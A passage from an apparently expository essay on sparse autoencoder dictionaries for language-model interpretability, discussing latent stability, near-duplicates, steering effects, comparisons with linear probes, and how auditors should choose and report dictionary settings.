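Ordinary dictionaries do better on this test, though far from perfectly, and their results also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with ones trained on 500 million tokens, keeping width and sparsity fixed. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the fully trained dictionary after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, although many benchmark scores were already close to those of the fully trained dictionary. In a different dictionary design, one loosely matched pair consisted of a latent from the small-data dictionary that responded to medical topics and a counterpart that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

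Training length is therefore another setting that changes the entries, and benchmark scores may not show its effect. Longer training also doesn't remove all dependence on the random start. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 dictionaries on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

They also reduced this dependence by pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and using the 16,384 most reproducible ones to start a new dictionary, which they trained briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and contained far fewer unstable latents. A publisher able to train several dictionaries could do the same, or could show on each page how often the entry reappeared across runs. Pooling makes the result depend much less on the random start, but somebody still has to choose how many latents to keep.

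A dictionary's most active latents also have problems. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 dictionaries and ranked latents by their average share of the total firing strength on an input. They gave a language model a latent's label and three texts, and asked it to order the texts by how strongly the latent fires on each. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six.

The language model was right 61.8% of the time for the most active quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it appeared in about two thirds of the dictionaries and in most designs, including nested ones. The most active quarter also had more near-duplicates per latent, typically 1.6 times the average. Users will probably see these latents often, since they contribute most to the reconstruction.

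Near-duplicates can make labels misleading for steering. In Zhang and Wang's Pythia dictionary, the latents for "the" and for possessives such as "whose" usually fire on different tokens. Zhang and Wang added each latent's direction to the activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions made the model more likely to produce the word "aim", by similar amounts, and their effects across prompts were closely aligned. A customer would see two controls with different labels that, at least in this test, do nearly the same thing.

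Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a more basic concern about whether sparse autoencoders are useful. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt the detector had not seen in training. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

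This result suggests that an auditor who already has good examples of a concept should train a probe instead of looking for the right dictionary entry. It is less informative about searching for concepts that nobody has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones.

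For discovery, a catalogue mainly has to pass the finding test. An entry that misses "Lily" can still show an auditor that the model represents female names. The auditor can then train a probe on examples of female names, but must collect them independently of the entry's firings, or the probe may learn the same exception. A catalogue used this way doesn't need perfect coverage, and its exact grain matters less. But if a concept has no entry at the chosen grain, the auditor may never think to collect examples of it.

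### Visible and hidden choices

Even if these designs only move the arbitrary choice, they can be an improvement if they let users see the choice and change it. People don't expect a map to have one correct scale, because they can see the scale and switch to another map. Similarly, a catalogue's website could let users change the grain by adjusting the threshold for a family, and immediately show which children appear or disappear. A user of a single wide dictionary would have to obtain or train another dictionary to find out what a different width would have shown.

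The designs differ in how much of the choice users can see. When several sizes are published side by side, each entry's address includes the width. In a nested dictionary, users can choose a prefix only if they know where the prefixes end, and the main documents for Gemma Scope 2 don't give those positions. Publishing them would take almost no effort. In a learned hierarchy, users can hide a bad link, but they can't change which latents training allowed to fire together.

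Someone who can adjust a setting may still not know when it is wrong. In the audit example, a threshold of 0.85 produces a clean list with 200 names missing. An auditor who saw only that list would have no reason to lower the threshold.

A choice of settings also makes it easier to find a pattern by accident. Gemma Scope 2 has twelve dictionaries at each of its main layers. Suppose each has a 5% chance of containing an entry that seems to confirm an auditor's suspicion but is really a coincidence. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one such entry would be

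$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

The real figure would probably be lower, because the dictionaries describe the same activations and share many entries. Still, an auditor who searches all twelve and reports only the best match will overstate the evidence.

Auditors can limit this problem by choosing the setting before they look at the results, or by reporting the results at every setting. In the example, the family returns 1,250 tokens at a threshold of 0.6, 1,000 at 0.75 and 800 at 0.85. A conclusion that holds for all three lists doesn't depend on which of these thresholds was chosen. If it holds for only one, readers can see that the setting affected it. A single published dictionary doesn't allow this check.

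Many users, especially customers who just want a control that works, will probably never change the settings, so the publisher's default is effectively the only level of detail they use. Google DeepMind chose the width it recommends for most users by its own judgement. A default like that would be easier to trust if the publisher also reported how the default's entries performed on coverage, control and retraining.
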